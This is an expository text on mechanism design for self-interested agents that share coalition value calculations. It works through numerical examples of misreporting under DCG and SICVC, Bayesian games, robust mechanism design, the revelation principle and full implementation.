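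But agent 1 can now lie about {1,3}, which is worth 6. The structure {2},{1,3} is worth 8, which is 3 less than the best structure, so agent 1 needs to overstate the value of {1,3} by more than 3. If it reports 10, the structure appears to be worth 12 and the search chooses it. The coalition {1,3} still earns only 6, so each member receives 3, which is triple what agent 1 would otherwise have received.

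| | Honest reports | Non-member lie: {2,3} reported as 7 | Member lie: {1,3} reported as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure that forms | {1},{2,3} | {3},{1,2} | {2},{1,3} |
| Agent 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Visible shortfall | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In general, let $V^*$ be the total value of the best structure and $V_C$ the total value of the best structure that contains $C$. Overstating $C$ by an amount $d$ makes it form if

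$$d > V^* - V_C.$$

The liar gains if its share of what $C$ really earns is more than it would have received in the best structure. Agent 1 easily meets this condition because it would receive only its solo value if it reported honestly.

Under DCG, agent 1 could do better still by also overstating its solo value. If it reports 12 for {1,3} and 3 for itself, the coalition structure {2},{1,3} appears to be worth 14 and {1},{2,3} appears to be worth 13. Splitting the true value of {1,3}, which is 6, by equal gains then gives agent 1 a payoff of 4 and agent 3 a payoff of 2.

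Agents can also gain by misreporting under N-DCA. It starts each array with the smallest gaps, so with three agents it would give {1,2} to agent 1. By reporting more than 10 for that pair, agent 1 would get a payoff of 3.5, the same as it got by understating {2,3}.

Riley and colleagues acknowledge that overstating a value may benefit an agent under DCG, though the shortfall of 4 would expose agent 1's lie once {1,3} started work. The agents could also ask agent 1 beforehand for the plan by which {1,3} would earn 10. Agent 1 has no such plan, whereas an agent that understates a value can show a real plan and conceal a better one.

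Suppose the agents went further and made agent 1 pay agent 3 whatever it had promised in its report. If agent 1 reported 10, it would owe agent 3 a payoff of 5 and keep 1, no more than it would get by reporting honestly. If it reported just above 9, it would still keep almost 1.5. This rule would therefore remove most, but not all, of the gain from misreporting.

Without such a rule, overstatements can escalate. An agent can't understate a value below 0 without arousing suspicion, but overstatement has no obvious upper limit. If agent 3 expects agent 1 to exaggerate, it can protect {2,3} by reporting a value of 20, and agent 1 can respond by reporting 25 for {1,3}. Agent 3 loses nothing by exaggerating if {2,3} forms, since the two members still divide the true value of 10. Such reports are of very little use in finding the best structure.

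An agent may also understate the value of a coalition it belongs to. Suppose the full group is worth 12 instead of 8 and agent 2 calculates its value. The full group is now the best structure and gives agent 2 a payoff of 4.67. But agent 2 would get 5.5 in {2,3}, so it can report the full group's value as 10 and let {2,3} form. This misreport creates no shortfall that would reveal it.

### Having a non-member check the value

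A year before DCG, Riley, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *Distributing Coalition Value Calculations to Self-Interested Agents*, outlined SICVC ("self-interested coalition value calculation"), an algorithm that combines the two approaches by having a member calculate each coalition's value and a non-member verify it. The agents find their own coalitions with increment arrays, as in DCG. An agent that calculates the value of a coalition $C$ also verifies the value of the coalition of all agents outside $C$. With six agents, for example, agent 1 calculates the value of {1,5,6} and verifies that of {2,3,4}.

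The argument that this makes agents honest has three premises:

1. An agent will not understate a coalition it belongs to, because it might then miss out on a coalition that would have been good for it.
2. An agent may want to overstate a coalition it belongs to, so someone else has to check the figure.
3. A non-member will do this checking properly, because an overstated coalition could displace one that the non-member would prefer.

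The second premise is right, as agent 1's lie about {1,3} shows, but the first is too strong. Riley and colleagues say that an agent that understates a value is not guaranteed to maximise its utility, but an agent may lie without a guarantee if it expects to gain. For example, agent 2 gains by understating the full group's value when the true value is 12.

The third premise holds for {1,3}. Agent 2 verifies that coalition's value and would receive 2 instead of 5.5 if the false 10 were accepted, so it has an incentive to object. But the premise does not cover false objections to correct values. Agent 1 calculates the value of {1} and therefore verifies that of {2,3}. Agent 3 correctly reports 10, but agent 1 can claim that the answer is 7, and it has a motive to understate the value because it does not belong to {2,3}.

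SICVC has no rule for deciding whom to believe when two reports conflict. If the agents always accepted the lower figure, agent 1 could keep {2,3} from forming by claiming 7, and if they always accepted the higher one, it could promote {1,3} by claiming 10. If they averaged the two figures, agent 1 could still manipulate the result by exaggerating more. A claim of 5 for {2,3} would lower the average to 7.5, low enough for {1,2} to form, and a claim of 13 for {1,3} would raise the average to 9.5, high enough for {1,3} to form.

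The agents could ask a third agent to repeat the disputed calculation. That would work in this example because the lie would hurt the third agent in both disputes (agent 2 in the first and agent 3 in the second). In other games, the third agent might gain from the lie.

The two agents responsible for a coalition might also agree to lie, and the way SICVC pairs them makes this easier. If agent $i$ calculates the value of $C$ and agent $j$ calculates the value of the coalition of everyone outside $C$, each verifies the other's figure, so the two control every report about that division of the agents into two coalitions.

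Suppose there are four agents, each worth 1 alone. The coalition {3,4} is worth 12, {1,3} and {2,4} are worth 6 each, and every other coalition of two or more is worth nothing. The best structure is {1},{2},{3,4}, which totals 14 and leaves agents 1 and 2 with 1 each. If the pointer starts at agent 1, that agent calculates the value of {1,3} and agent 2 that of {2,4}, and each verifies the other's result. Agent 1 reports {1,3} as 9 instead of 6, and agent 2 confirms it. The structure {1,3},{2,4} then appears to be worth 15, so it forms, and agents 1 and 2 receive 3 each. Neither has to bribe the other, because both gain directly from the lie. Agents 3 and 4 lose 3 each.

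In the three-agent example, such an agreement would not be profitable. Agent 1 gains 2.5 if {2,3} appears to be worth 7, but agent 3, which calculates that value, loses 3.5. Agent 1 gains 2 by overstating {1,3}, but the verifier, agent 2, loses 3.5. In both cases the loss exceeds agent 1's gain, so agent 1 could not use that gain to fund a large enough bribe.

Verification has two further limitations. The coalition of all the agents has no non-member to check its value, which the pointer assigns to agent 1 in the three-agent example. Verifying values also roughly doubles the work. With 25 agents, there would be 33,554,431 values to calculate and 33,554,430 to verify. Even if verifying a value means calculating it again, the total is less than a sixth of the work required if every agent calculated the values of all its own coalitions.

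The members-only rule has the stronger case of the two basic proposals. It gives agents a reason to do the work, and it replaces many hidden understatements with overstatements that come to light if the coalition forms. But it does not protect agents when they cannot act on a shortfall afterwards, and a member that prefers another coalition can still hide the value of the one it is calculating. The 2015 paper on DCG dropped the verifiers and suggested making the algorithm "incentive compatible", meaning that agents do best by telling the truth. Riley's thesis proposes placing DCG inside a mechanism, a set of rules that turns the agents' reports into an outcome. It would treat the result as a Bayesian game, in which each agent knows its own information but has only probabilities for what the others know.

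## Why is misreporting modelled as a Bayesian game?

Whether a lie pays can depend on values that the liar has not seen. Under DCG, agent 1 calculates the value of {1,3} and agent 3 that of {2,3}. Suppose agent 1 thinks that {2,3} is worth 10 with probability $q$ and 7 otherwise, and expects agent 3 to report it honestly. If agent 1 is honest too, it earns 1 on its own when {2,3} is worth 10, and 3.5 in {1,2} when {2,3} is worth 7. If it reports {1,3} as 10 instead of 6, that coalition forms in both cases and agent 1 earns 3. The lie therefore raises its expected payoff only if

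$$3 > q + 3.5(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be greater than 0.2.

Agent 3 faces a similar decision. When {2,3} is worth 7, an honest agent 3 ends up alone with a payoff of 1. If it reports 9 and agent 1 is honest, {2,3} forms and agent 3 earns 3. But if agent 1 exaggerates, agent 3 needs to report more than 11. The best report for each of these two agents therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

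### Harsanyi's lottery

Until the late 1960s, game theorists dealt almost entirely with players who know the rules and one another's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to an apparent infinite regress. A player who does not know another's payoffs has to form an expectation about them, then an expectation about what the other player expects, and so on. With 25 agents, each would need 24 expectations about payoffs and 576 about the other agents' expectations.

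Harsanyi avoided the regress by treating the missing information as the result of a lottery held before the game. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only part of the result. Similarly, card players know what is in the deck but see only their own hands. The standard methods of game theory apply to such a game because the players know all its rules, including the odds of the lottery.

In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs. Two of the lottery's four parts determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two results that concern it. A player's type is everything it knows privately, so a type can include knowledge about other players as well as facts about the player's own situation.

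### Types, strategies and equilibrium

A Bayesian game has a set of players. Each player $i$ has a set of possible types $T_i$, a set of actions, and a payoff function $u_i$, which may depend on everyone's actions and types. A prior $\mu$ gives the probability of every combination of types.

An agent's type is the list of coalition values it has calculated. In the running example, under the 2005 version of DCVC, agent 1's type is (1, 10, 8), the values of {1}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. Agent 2's type is (2, 6) and agent 3's is (1, 8). Together, the three types contain every coalition's value.

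| Bayesian game | Shared calculation |
|---|---|
| Player | Agent |
| Type | The values in the agent's calculation share |
| Prior | Probabilities over possible tables of coalition values |
| Action | The values the agent reports |
| Strategy | A rule that gives a report for every list of values the agent might calculate |
| Payoff | The agent's share of what its coalition really earns |

A strategy specifies what an agent would report for each type it could have, including types it turns out not to have. Agent 1 may know that {2,3} is worth 10, but the others do not, so to interpret agent 1's report they must consider what it would have reported if the value had been 7.

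In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no agent of any type can raise its expected payoff by changing its report while the others keep to their strategies. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ the strategies of the others, then for every type $t_i$ and every possible report $r_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i}), t)\mid t_i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(r_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i}), t)\mid t_i\big].$$

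The expectation runs over the other agents' types, using the probabilities that agent $i$ assigns to them once it knows its own.

Besides the types and the prior, the game needs a mechanism, which a designer chooses and which may include payments. In the running example, the mechanism consists of the structure search and the equal-gain split. It is a direct mechanism, because each agent's only message is a report of its type. A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting by every agent is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. To get honest reports, the designer can change the mechanism but not the types or the prior.

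### A lie that hides the value completely

The smallest useful version of the game has two possible tables of coalition values. Suppose coalition {2,3} is worth 10 with probability $p$ and 7 otherwise. Only agent 1 knows which, and everyone knows all the other values.

Since the others would not believe any other figure, agent 1 has to report either 7 or 10. That gives it four possible strategies:

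| Agent 1's strategy | Structure if {2,3} is worth 10 | Structure if {2,3} is worth 7 | Agent 1's expected payoff | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | {1},{2,3} | {3},{1,2} | 3.5 − 2.5*p* | 9 + 2*p* |
| Always report 7 | {3},{1,2} | {3},{1,2} | 3.5 | 9 |
| Always report 10 | {1},{2,3} | {1},{2,3} | 1 | 8 + 3*p* |
| Report the wrong value | {3},{1,2} | {1},{2,3} | 1 + 2.5*p* | 8 + *p* |

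Agent 1 does best by always reporting 7. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types send the same report. If agent 1 were honest, a report of 7 would prove that {2,3} was worth 7. In this equilibrium, agents 2 and 3 learn nothing from the report, so they still assign probability $p$ to {2,3} being worth 10.

Agent 1's lie lowers the agents' expected total by $2p$ compared with honest reporting. If $p$ is greater than one third, they can recover part of this loss by ignoring agent 1 and relying on the prior to always form {2,3}. This gives an expected total of $8 + 3p$, compared with 9 from searching with agent 1's false reports. When $p$ is one half, the expected total is 10 with honest reports, 9 with false ones, and 9.5 from always forming {2,3}.

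Agent 1's best strategy is the same for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so predicting this lie does not require a precise prior. The prior is needed to calculate the expected loss from the lie and to determine whether the agents should disregard the report.

### Private information about other agents' payoffs

In a simple auction, a bidder's private information is how much it would pay for the item. A bidder that values the item more is willing to bid more, so its bid can reveal its type. Agent 1's private information is the value of {2,3}, which affects what agents 2 and 3 can earn together but not what agent 1 earns, which is 1 alone and 3.5 in {1,2}. Both types of agent 1 therefore rank the coalition structures in the same way, and any report that suits one suits the other. As long as the reports affect only which structure forms, agent 1 has no reason to report differently when the value is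 7 than when it is 10.

Harsanyi's model can represent this kind of information because it allows one player to know facts about another player's payoffs and lets each payoff depend on every player's type. A fact that nobody knows is not part of any player's type, so the players replace it with an average. For example, if no agent had calculated the value of the full group, each would use the value it expected.

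The agents' types are also likely to be correlated. The values of {1,2} and {2,3} both depend on what agent 2 can contribute, such as the size of its truck. Suppose each coalition has a high value with probability 0.5, and both have high values with probability 0.4. If agent 1 calculates a high value for {2,3}, it should raise its probability that {1,2} also has a high value from 0.5 to 0.8.

The correlation is perfect if two agents calculate the same value, as they would in SICVC if the verifier repeated the work. Harsanyi represents shared knowledge by giving each player its own copy of the same variable. The prior then gives zero probability to the copies differing, so two conflicting reports prove that at least one agent has lied or made a mistake. Designers can use correlation between types to set payments, but there is less of it in DCVC because each value is assigned to only one agent.

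### Uncertainty about unfinished calculations

The prior raises a difficulty that does not arise for Harsanyi's competing firms. A firm cannot discover its rival's costs by reasoning alone. But if all the inputs to the coalition values are public, as Riley assumes, each agent has the information it needs to calculate the whole table. A standard Bayesian player gives probability 1 to anything that follows from what it knows, so it would know every coalition's value without doing any work. The agents would then have no private information to misreport and no calculation to share.

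The model can still describe agents that have finished their shares and are about to report. If agent 3 does not know the value of {2,3} and will not calculate it before reporting, its decision is the same whether the value depends on a coin toss or on a routing problem it has not solved. The agents could base the prior on experience. If {2,3} was worth about 10 on 60 of the last 100 days and about 7 on the rest, 0.6 is a reasonable value for $p$.

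However, an agent can usually calculate more than its share, so it has some choice over its type. Bergemann and Välimäki's *Information in Mechanism Design* surveys research on mechanisms whose participants decide what information to acquire. To extend the two-type example in this way, one can add an earlier stage in which agents 2 and 3 may check the value of {2,3}.

Suppose agent 1 always reports 7, and anyone who repeats the calculation can prove the result. With probability $p$, checking would raise agent 3's payoff from 1 to 4.5, so the check is worth $3.5p$ to agent 3. It would raise agent 2's payoff from 4.5 to 5.5, so it is worth only $p$ to agent 2. If $p$ is 0.5 and the calculation costs 1, agent 3 will check and agent 2 will not. Agent 1 then has to allow for the check when deciding what to report. The extended model still assumes that agents 2 and 3 can judge what the answer would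 be worth before they have it.

The calculations become infeasible with many agents. With 25 agents and just two possible values for each coalition, there would be $2^{33,554,431}$ possible tables of coalition values. Agents that have to share the work of calculating one table cannot average over all of them. Their rough estimates may also contradict one another in ways that only further calculation would reveal.

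*bayesian games* (2010), a set of blog notes, points out that nobody could ever prove that a particular conflict can't be modelled by a sufficiently complicated Bayesian game. The players may still be unable to solve that game themselves. The model is still useful to a designer examining the incentives in small cases, but it is much less convincing as a description of how 25 agents would choose their reports.

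### Do the agents share a prior?

Harsanyi also assumes that the players start from the same prior. Their beliefs may differ during the game, but only because they have seen different parts of the lottery's result. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) calls a game consistent if some common prior could have produced all the players' beliefs, and shows that this prior is essentially unique. Harsanyi argues that theorists should treat games as consistent unless they have a special reason not to.

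Agents that work on similar deliveries every day and see the same records may well have a common prior, but competing companies with separate records probably do not. If agent 2 thinks that $p$ is 0.2 and agent 3 thinks it is 0.6, and neither has private information, no common prior can account for both beliefs. They would also disagree about whether to ignore agent 1's report, since ignoring it raises the expected total only if $p$ is above one third.

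The economist Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theory took too much for granted about what players know of one another's beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2012) start from this complaint in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. They observe that theoretically optimal mechanisms are often too complicated to use, or too sensitive to details the designer will not know.

One remedy is to expand an agent's type to include its beliefs as well as the values it has calculated. This can overturn familiar results. For example, first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue on average in the standard private-value model. Bergemann and Morris describe a model by Fang and Morris (2006) in which each bidder also receives a noisy signal of its opponent's valuation. In that model, the two formats bring in different revenue, and neither always brings in more.

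Another remedy is to demand more of the mechanism, so that honesty is the best choice under a wider range of beliefs:

| Requirement | Honest reporting must be best for each agent |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | On average over the other agents' types, if the others are honest |
| Ex post | For every combination of the other agents' types, if the others are honest |
| Dominant-strategy | For every combination of the other agents' types, whatever the others report |

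An agent in an ex post equilibrium would not want to change its report even after learning everyone else's values, so the prior no longer matters. But each agent must still expect the others to be honest.

The dominant-strategy requirement is harder to meet when agents hold information about one another's payoffs. Suppose agent 1 has found that {2,3} is worth 10, and agent 3 reports that {1,2} is worth 8. If agent 3's report is true, agent 1 would rather be in {1,2}, so it should report 7 for {2,3}. But if {1,2} is really worth 2, agent 1 would earn 0.5 in that coalition and 1 on its own, so it should report 10. Agent 1 has the same information in both cases, and a dominant-strategy mechanism would have to make honesty agent 1's best choice in both.

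In *Robust Mechanism Design*, their original paper on the subject, Bergemann and Morris show that this difference disappears if agents know their own payoffs from every outcome, because the ex post and dominant-strategy requirements then coincide. They also show that achieving a goal under every possible set of beliefs is equivalent to achieving it ex post if the designer specifies a single outcome for every combination of types, or if payments can take any size and need not balance.

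The equivalence can fail if the payments have to balance. This matters for coalitions, because without outside money the agents can divide only what they earn. A designer might then care only about the best coalition structure and accept any balanced payments. In such cases, a mechanism that adapts its payments to the agents' beliefs may succeed where no ex post mechanism can.

Zhou (2025) also argues for rules that do not depend on beliefs. When a group chooses between two alternatives without payments, and the designer does not know what the voters believe about one another, dominant-strategy voting rules such as generalized majority voting are the best robust choice. Coalition formation is harder, since even three agents have five structures to choose from and may know more about one another's payoffs than about their own.

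For shared calculation, the ex post requirement seems the best standard. It does not rely on a prior, which the agents may be unable to agree on, and it does not require agent 1 to be honest when agent 3's lies have changed the payoff from honesty. A Bayesian mechanism may still be worth using if the agents have good records from similar problems, particularly if they cannot afford the payments an ex post mechanism would need.

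### Coalitions under uncertainty

Most research on coalitions with private information is about a different kind of type. *Bayesian Coalitional Games* (Ieong and Shoham, 2008) uses the example of a carpenter, a painter and a stonemason who are considering building houses together. Each knows their own skill but not the others', so none of them can be sure what the partnership will earn.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, had already studied agents in this position that form coalitions repeatedly and learn from the results. Such learning could help undo agent 1's lie. If $p$ is only 0.1, forming {2,3} as an experiment lowers the expected total from 9 to 8.3 in that round. But the experiment has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a structure that earns 2 more in every later round, so it is worthwhile if the values stay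 the same for at least four more rounds.

*Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty*, by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, models the negotiations as a Bayesian game in which agents take turns making proposals and update their beliefs after each move. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007) also extends the core to agents with such beliefs. In the weakest of its three versions, an outcome is stable unless the members of some coalition all believe they would do better by leaving together. Stability therefore depends on what agents believe they could earn, which gives an informed agent a reason to influence those beliefs.

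Ieong and Shoham distinguish three versions of the core by when the agents consider leaving. In the ex ante core, they decide whether to leave before anyone has private information. In the ex interim core, each knows its own information, and in the ex post core, everyone knows everything. The agents agree on a contract that states what each will receive for every possible table of values.

For example, suppose the full group is worth 15.5 and $p$ is 0.5. A contract pays agents 1, 2 and 3 the amounts 7, 4.5 and 4, whatever {2,3} is worth. Agents 2 and 3 receive 8.5 between them, which is what they expect {2,3} to earn, so they have no reason to leave. The contract is in the ex ante and ex interim cores, but not in the ex post core, because agents 2 and 3 would leave if they learned that {2,3} was worth 10.

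If the others believed a false report that {2,3} is worth 7, the most agent 1 could receive in the core would rise from 5.5 to 8.5, as before. Bayesian agents would not believe the report, because they know that agent 1 would report 7 whether or not it was true, and they would limit agent 1's payoff to 7. When {2,3} is worth 10, they still lose by not knowing it, but less than if they believed the report.

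Ieong and Shoham also consider what agents can infer from one another's willingness to leave. If an informed agent would accept a new contract only when a particular table is true, its partners should judge the contract as if that table were true. But in Ieong and Shoham's model, contracts take effect after everyone has learned the true table. The agents in the running example might never learn what {2,3} was worth, so they could not enforce a contract that depended on it.

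*Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information* (Myerson, 2007) comes closer to the problem of false reports. An outcome counts as feasible only if an incentive compatible mechanism can produce it, and a group that wants to break away also needs a plan under which its own members would report honestly. A mediator organises the breakaway and may choose its members at random. Myerson proved that some outcomes resist every such plan if the agents can make side payments, their types are independent and the game is balanced (the standard condition for a core to exist). The mechanism may have to offer severance payments to discourage agents from leaving.

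The theorem does not cover the running example, whose core is empty even when everyone knows all the values. The independence condition will also often fail when agents calculate values from the same inputs. Myerson's approach considers only mechanisms in which agents report their types honestly. This restriction loses no generality if every equilibrium of every other mechanism has a truthful equivalent, as the revelation principle states.

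## What does the revelation principle guarantee?

The revelation principle guarantees that any outcome agents reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism, with or without lying, can also be reached through a direct mechanism in which they all report honestly. If every agent has a dominant strategy in the original mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct one. If the agents' original strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, honest reporting is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in the direct mechanism, under the same prior.

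The first version of the revelation principle came from voting theory. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system that leaves nothing to chance sometimes gives a voter a reason to misrepresent their preferences. The proof covers all "game forms", which are rules that turn players' actions into outcomes without specifying what the players want. The committee for the 2007 economics prize credits Gibbard with this first version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), and lists five independent extensions of it to Bayesian equilibrium. One was by Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem*, a working paper published in a journal two years later. Another was by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, which proves both versions.

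### The incentive constraints and the proof

Let $g(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ be the outcome that the original mechanism produces from the agents' messages, and let $s_i(t_i)$ be the message that agent $i$ sends in equilibrium when its type is $t_i$. The truthful equivalent is the direct mechanism

$$h(t_1,\dots,t_n) = g\big(s_1(t_1),\dots,s_n(t_n)\big).$$

Let $u_i(x,t)$ be agent $i$'s payoff from outcome $x$ when the true types are $t$. A direct mechanism $h$ is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent $i$, every true type $t_i$ and every false report $r_i$,

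$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(t_i,t_{-i}),t)\mid t_i\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(h(r_i,t_{-i}),t)\mid t_i\big].$$

These inequalities are the incentive constraints. An agent with $k$ possible types has $k(k-1)$ of them, one for each pair of a true type and a false one. For dominant strategies there is no averaging, and the inequality

$$u_i(h(t_i,r_{-i}),t) \ge u_i(h(r_i,r_{-i}),t)$$

must hold for all true types $t$ and all reports $r_{-i}$ by the other agents.

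To see why $h$ satisfies the constraints, imagine a mediator who runs it as follows:

1. Each agent privately reports a type to the mediator.
2. The mediator works out the message that an agent of that type would have sent in the old equilibrium.
3. The mediator enters these messages into the old mechanism and carries out the result.

If everyone is honest, the mediator enters the messages that the agents would have sent themselves, so the outcome is the same as in the old mechanism. If agent $i$ claims to be of type $r_i$, the mediator enters $s_i(r_i)$ on its behalf. But agent $i$ could have sent that message itself in the old mechanism, and it would not have gained by doing so because its strategy was an equilibrium strategy. It therefore has no reason to lie to the mediator. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) applies this argument to auctions, where a bidder that could gain by lying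 to the seller could already have gained in the old auction by "lying to himself".

The proof for dominant strategies is the same, except that the old message was best whatever the others sent. If an agent chose its message at random in the old equilibrium, the mediator makes that random choice for it.

### The truthful equivalent of agent 1's lie

In the two-type example, agent 1 always reports 7 for {2,3}, although the true value is 10 with probability $p$. In the equivalent truthful mechanism, the mediator enters 7 for agent 1 regardless of what agent 1 reports.

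| | {2,3} is worth 10 | {2,3} is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's report in the original mechanism | 7 | 7 |
| Agent 1's report in the truthful equivalent | 10 | 7 |
| Figure the mediator enters | 7 | 7 |
| Structure that forms | {3},{1,2} | {3},{1,2} |
| Total | 9 | 9 |
| Highest possible total | 11 | 9 |

Agent 1 earns 3.5 whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. The mediator now learns the true value of {2,3}, but the agents still lose 2 whenever that value is 10. If the mediator used the report to choose the best structure, agent 1 would report 7 again.

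The same thing happens in a trading example from Myerson's (2007) *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a possible buyer. The values are independent and equally likely to be high or low. A mediator asks both traders for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of 0 expects a profit of 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming 80. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest. The truthful equivalent sets a price of 90 if the buyer reports 100, whatever the seller reports. Both traders can then be honest, but they still fail to trade when their values are 0 and 20.

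### Ruling out every mechanism at once

A designer could invent any number of mechanisms, with bids, counter-offers or several rounds of messages. The revelation principle lets the designer find the limits of them all by studying only incentive compatible direct mechanisms. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describe this as converting a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one. The designer chooses the best rule that satisfies the incentive constraints instead of predicting how agents would play each possible game.

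In the two-type example, suppose the designer keeps the equal-gain split and uses no payments, but may choose the coalition structure at random. Let $U(10)$ and $U(7)$ be agent 1's expected payoffs from reporting 10 and from reporting 7. Agent 1's payoff in a given structure does not depend on the value of {2,3}, so the two incentive constraints are $U(10) \ge U(7)$ and $U(7) \ge U(10)$. Agent 1 must therefore expect the same payoff, $U$, from either report.

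$U$ can be anything from 1, which agent 1 earns on its own, to 3.5, which it earns in {1,2}. For any $U$ in this range, the highest expected total comes from a mixture of {1},{2,3} and {3},{1,2}. It is $11 - 0.8(U-1)$ when {2,3} is worth 10 and $8 + 0.4(U-1)$ when {2,3} is worth 7. Averaging over the two cases gives

$$8 + 3p + (0.4 - 1.2p)(U-1).$$

This rises with $U$ if $p$ is below one third, so the best choice is then always to form {1,2}, and it falls with $U$ if $p$ is above one third, so the best choice is then always to form {2,3}. Neither choice uses agent 1's report. The highest expected total is the larger of 9 and $8+3p$, which the agents can already reach by either searching with agent 1's false report or ignoring that report.

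The revelation principle implies that no equilibrium of any mechanism can beat this limit under the same conditions. If one did, its truthful equivalent would satisfy both constraints and beat the limit too. A cleverer way of questioning agent 1 therefore won't help unless the designer can also change what agent 1 earns.

Myerson uses the same method in the trading example. A direct mechanism there needs a probability of trade and a price for each of the four combinations of values, so it has eight variables. After a simple substitution, the designer can find the best mechanism by linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. Under that mechanism, the traders miss a profitable trade with probability 1/12, and no equilibrium of any other mechanism does better.

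Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no mechanism can in general ensure that two traders with independent private values make every profitable trade, if the traders are free to refuse and nobody subsidises them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that when both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible mechanism produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. That mechanism captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

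### Honesty that depends on what others do

The truthful equivalent of a Bayesian equilibrium is only Bayesian incentive compatible, so honesty may be best on average but not in every case. In Myerson's best trading mechanism, a seller with a value of 0 expects 33.33 whether it reports honestly or claims 80. But if this seller learned before reporting that the buyer had reported 100, it would expect 50 from honesty and 66.67 from the lie. The mediator therefore has to keep the reports secret until both are in. Agents that announce coalition values one after another could undermine a Bayesian mechanism in the same way.

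Dasgupta and colleagues had already proved in 1979 that if agents know their own payoffs, only a dominant-strategy mechanism avoids this dependence on beliefs. They also show that the revelation principle does not extend to every theory of behaviour. In one example, agents choose the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, and some agents have several such strategies. An indirect mechanism achieves the designer's goal with these agents, but no truthful direct mechanism does.

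### When honesty is only one of several equilibria

Hammond, one of the principle's discoverers, complains in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (1989) that people often treat incentive compatibility as sufficient for achieving a goal when it is only necessary. The incentive constraints ensure that agents have no reason to lie if they expect one another to be honest, but agents who expect lies may have no reason to tell the truth.

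In the SICVC example with four agents, {3,4} is worth 12 and {1,3} and {2,4} are worth 6 each. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both calculate the value of {1,3}, and all the other values are public. If their two reports differ, the agents use the lower figure and fine agents 1 and 2 one unit each.

Honesty is an equilibrium. If both report 6, then {3,4} forms, and agents 1 and 2 earn 1 each. If only one of them reports 9, {3,4} still forms and both pay the fine. But it is also an equilibrium for both to report 9. The structure {1,3},{2,4} then forms, and agents 1 and 2 earn 3 each. If one of them switched to the truth, it would end up alone, pay the fine and earn nothing. The fine discourages either agent from deviating alone in both equilibria, and both agents prefer the one in which they lie. Hammond cites a 1984 paper by Demski and Sappington with a similar result, in which two agents who know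 about each other can both gain by moving to an untruthful equilibrium.

Bad equilibria can exist even when honesty is a dominant strategy. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with a majority vote among three agents. In the running example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 vote on whether to work as one group, which pays them 2.33, 3.33 and 2.33, or to stay separate, which pays them 1, 2 and 1. Each agent prefers the group, so voting for it is a dominant strategy. But if all three vote to stay separate, no agent can change the result by switching its own vote, so this is also a Nash equilibrium.

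The truthful equivalent can also have bad equilibria that the original mechanism lacked. In another of Dasgupta and colleagues' examples, two players each have two possible types but can choose from three messages. The truthful equivalent keeps only one message for each type. In the original mechanism, certain lies made the liar worse off only if the other player sent its third message, so without those messages they no longer do so. If both players tell such lies, they reach an outcome that is not among the acceptable ones, and another outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

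With dominant strategies, this problem cannot arise if no agent is ever indifferent between two outcomes. Coalition formation usually fails this condition, because an agent that ends up alone earns the same solo value however the others group themselves.

### Making every equilibrium acceptable

Full implementation is the stricter requirement that every equilibrium of a mechanism lead to an acceptable outcome. Some authors also require every acceptable outcome to be an equilibrium outcome, which makes no difference if only one outcome is acceptable in each situation. Maskin gave the first general account of when this is possible, in a 1977 paper about agents who know one another's preferences.

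Maskin's main condition is monotonicity. Suppose an outcome is acceptable in one situation, and in a second situation no agent prefers an alternative to it unless they already did in the first. Monotonicity requires the outcome to remain acceptable in the second situation. The condition is necessary because, if certain messages form an equilibrium leading to that outcome in the first situation, no agent has a new reason to change their message in the second, so the same messages are still an equilibrium.

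The goal of forming the structure with the highest total value can fail this test. In the four-agent example, {1},{2},{3,4} has the highest total, 14. If {3,4} were worth 9 instead of 12, that structure would total 11, and {1,3},{2,4} would be best with 12. Yet all four agents would rank the structures as before. Agents 3 and 4 would still prefer to work together, since they would earn 4.5 each instead of 3, and the payoffs of agents 1 and 2 would not change. Without payments or lotteries, any set of messages that is an equilibrium in one case is therefore an equilibrium in the other, so full implementation is impossible even if every agent knows every value.

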